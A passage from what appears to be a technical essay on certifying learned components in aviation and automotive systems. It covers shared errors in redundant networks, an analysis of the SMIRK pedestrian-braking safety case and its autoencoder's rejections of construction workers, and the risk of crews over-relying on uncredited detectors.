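The developers did this analysis themselves, but it is a useful demonstration. They go through the objectives one at a time and reach level C without claiming that anyone can explain an individual weight. They also include a tool that links each image to the condition it represents, so a reviewer can see which conditions have few images. One set has 552 images, of which 48 show snow. If a network made no errors on those 48, the team could claim with 95% confidence only that its error rate in snow was below about 6%.

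The main gap is errors that both networks make. Dmitriev and colleagues chose the threshold by availability, and they do not report how often both networks agree on a wrong sign. The language-model results showed that networks from different developers can share many mistakes, and these two networks also have the same job. Their images follow the same list of conditions, which covers three airports from dawn to dusk, so neither network has images taken at night. The networks might disagree on a sign at night, which would let the comparator catch the error, but nothing in the design ensures that they will.

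All the images come from simulators. Out-of-distribution detection, model robustness and the autonomous version are left for future work. The same scheme would need both networks at level B for a catastrophic function, which is beyond the present limits.

### A detector that can stop a car from braking

One published safety case for cars does rely substantially on a learned detector. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the learned part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator.

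1. A radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds.
2. A network with about 7.5 million parameters looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder rebuilds that part of the image, and the system rejects the detection if the copy differs too much from the original.
4. Simple rules check that the result is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.
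5. If the detection survives, the car brakes at full power.

A rejection leaves the driver in control. The autoencoder is meant to prevent ghost braking, Borg and colleagues' term for braking for something that is not a person. They rate this hazard as potentially fatal and say the driver would have no chance to counteract it. They rate missing a pedestrian as more severe but also more controllable, since the driver can still brake.

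Road vehicles use the automotive safety integrity level, which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. It depends on severity, controllability and how often the situation arises. Borg and colleagues assess only severity and controllability and assign no integrity level. RISE, the Swedish research institute responsible for SMIRK, puts compliance with the main automotive functional safety standard outside the project and assumes it. So SMIRK is good evidence of how a learned detector affects a system, but it is not a precedent for using one at any particular level.

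Engineers who had not worked on the model tested it on about 209,000 new images.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The system meets the limit on false detections only with the autoencoder, so the safety case relies on it. Within 80 metres, the autoencoder removed 307 false detections, but it also removed 2,762 correct ones, all less than 50 metres from the car. The last row is also doubtful, because the written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of runs, while the evaluation applies a limit of 3%. If 1% is correct, the network meets the requirement alone but not with the autoencoder.

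The breakdown by type of pedestrian is the most instructive result, although Borg and colleagues do not discuss it. The test images show three people, a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Of the 2,762 correct detections the autoencoder rejected, 2,546 were of the construction worker. The training images show a man in casual clothes, a businessman and a woman in business-casual clothes, and probably nothing that looks like a road worker's outfit. The autoencoder flagged unfamiliar images, as required, and so cancelled braking for a person in the road.

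The design makes such a rejection worse, because once the autoencoder flags an object, the object stays rejected for the rest of the encounter. In the system tests, the car braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and in 25 variations of them, but it still hit the pedestrian in two of the basic scenarios, where the distance was very short. Braking in all 50 tests supports only a claim that the car fails to brake in fewer than about 6% of encounters, so the tests do not rule out the 3% rate that the image tests suggest.

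The conditions were also very favourable, with a rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The objects that should not trigger braking were plain shapes such as cones and pyramids, with no animals or blown litter. The autoencoder is off within 10 metres of the car because its results there were unreliable. Borg and colleagues first gave it the whole image, which worked for nightfall and heavy fog but not for objects, so they switched to the area inside the network's bounding box. The autoencoder therefore never runs on a pedestrian the network has missed. RISE states that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

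### How people come to rely on an uncredited detector

Even if the safety assessment leaves the detector out, people may come to rely on it. A crew that has flown for years with the caption dark may start to treat a dark caption as confirmation that the guidance is right. An engineer who gets complaints about needless go-arounds may widen the simple monitor's threshold because the detector is there as well. An airline may want to land in worse weather because the detector has a good record.

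Reliance can leave an aircraft worse off than it would be without the detector. Suppose the network gives dangerous guidance on one approach in 100,000, and an attentive crew catches 99% of those errors by checking other instruments and looking outside. One dangerous error in 10 million approaches then gets past them. Now add a detector that flags half of the errors, and assume the crew always responds correctly to a flag. If the crew relaxes when there is no flag and catches only 90% of the remaining errors, the rate becomes

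$$10^{-5} \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 5 \times 10^{-7},$$

which is five times higher than before. The detector would have to flag 90% of the errors just to make up for the lost attention. In the runway experiment, three monitors together caught 48%.

None of this appears in the assessment, which gave the detector no role. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) raises a related problem for cars. A part rated as needing only ordinary quality management, with no integrity level, can still be involved in a hazard when the function does not perform well enough. The automotive standard for such hazards also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and excessive trust in a warning is easy to foresee. SMIRK has the same weakness. Its developers consider a missed pedestrian controllable because the driver can brake, but that holds only if the driver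 is not relying on SMIRK to brake.

The safest way to use an uncredited detector is probably to hide its flags from the crew and record them for engineers to review on the ground, where a false alarm takes a few minutes of someone's time. The recordings could also reveal causes of error that nobody had listed, whose contribution is the hardest quantity to estimate in any claim about fault coverage. However, flags reviewed after a flight can't help the crew during it.

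If the flag goes to the crew or to the disconnection logic, the manufacturer can test for reliance on it before certification. In a simulator, some crews would fly with a working detector and others with one that has silently failed, and the manufacturer would compare how many wrong positions each group catches. In service, the airline could be required to keep the same weather limits and procedures whether or not the detector is working. If it cannot, the operation is taking safety credit for the detector, which then needs a design assurance level to match.
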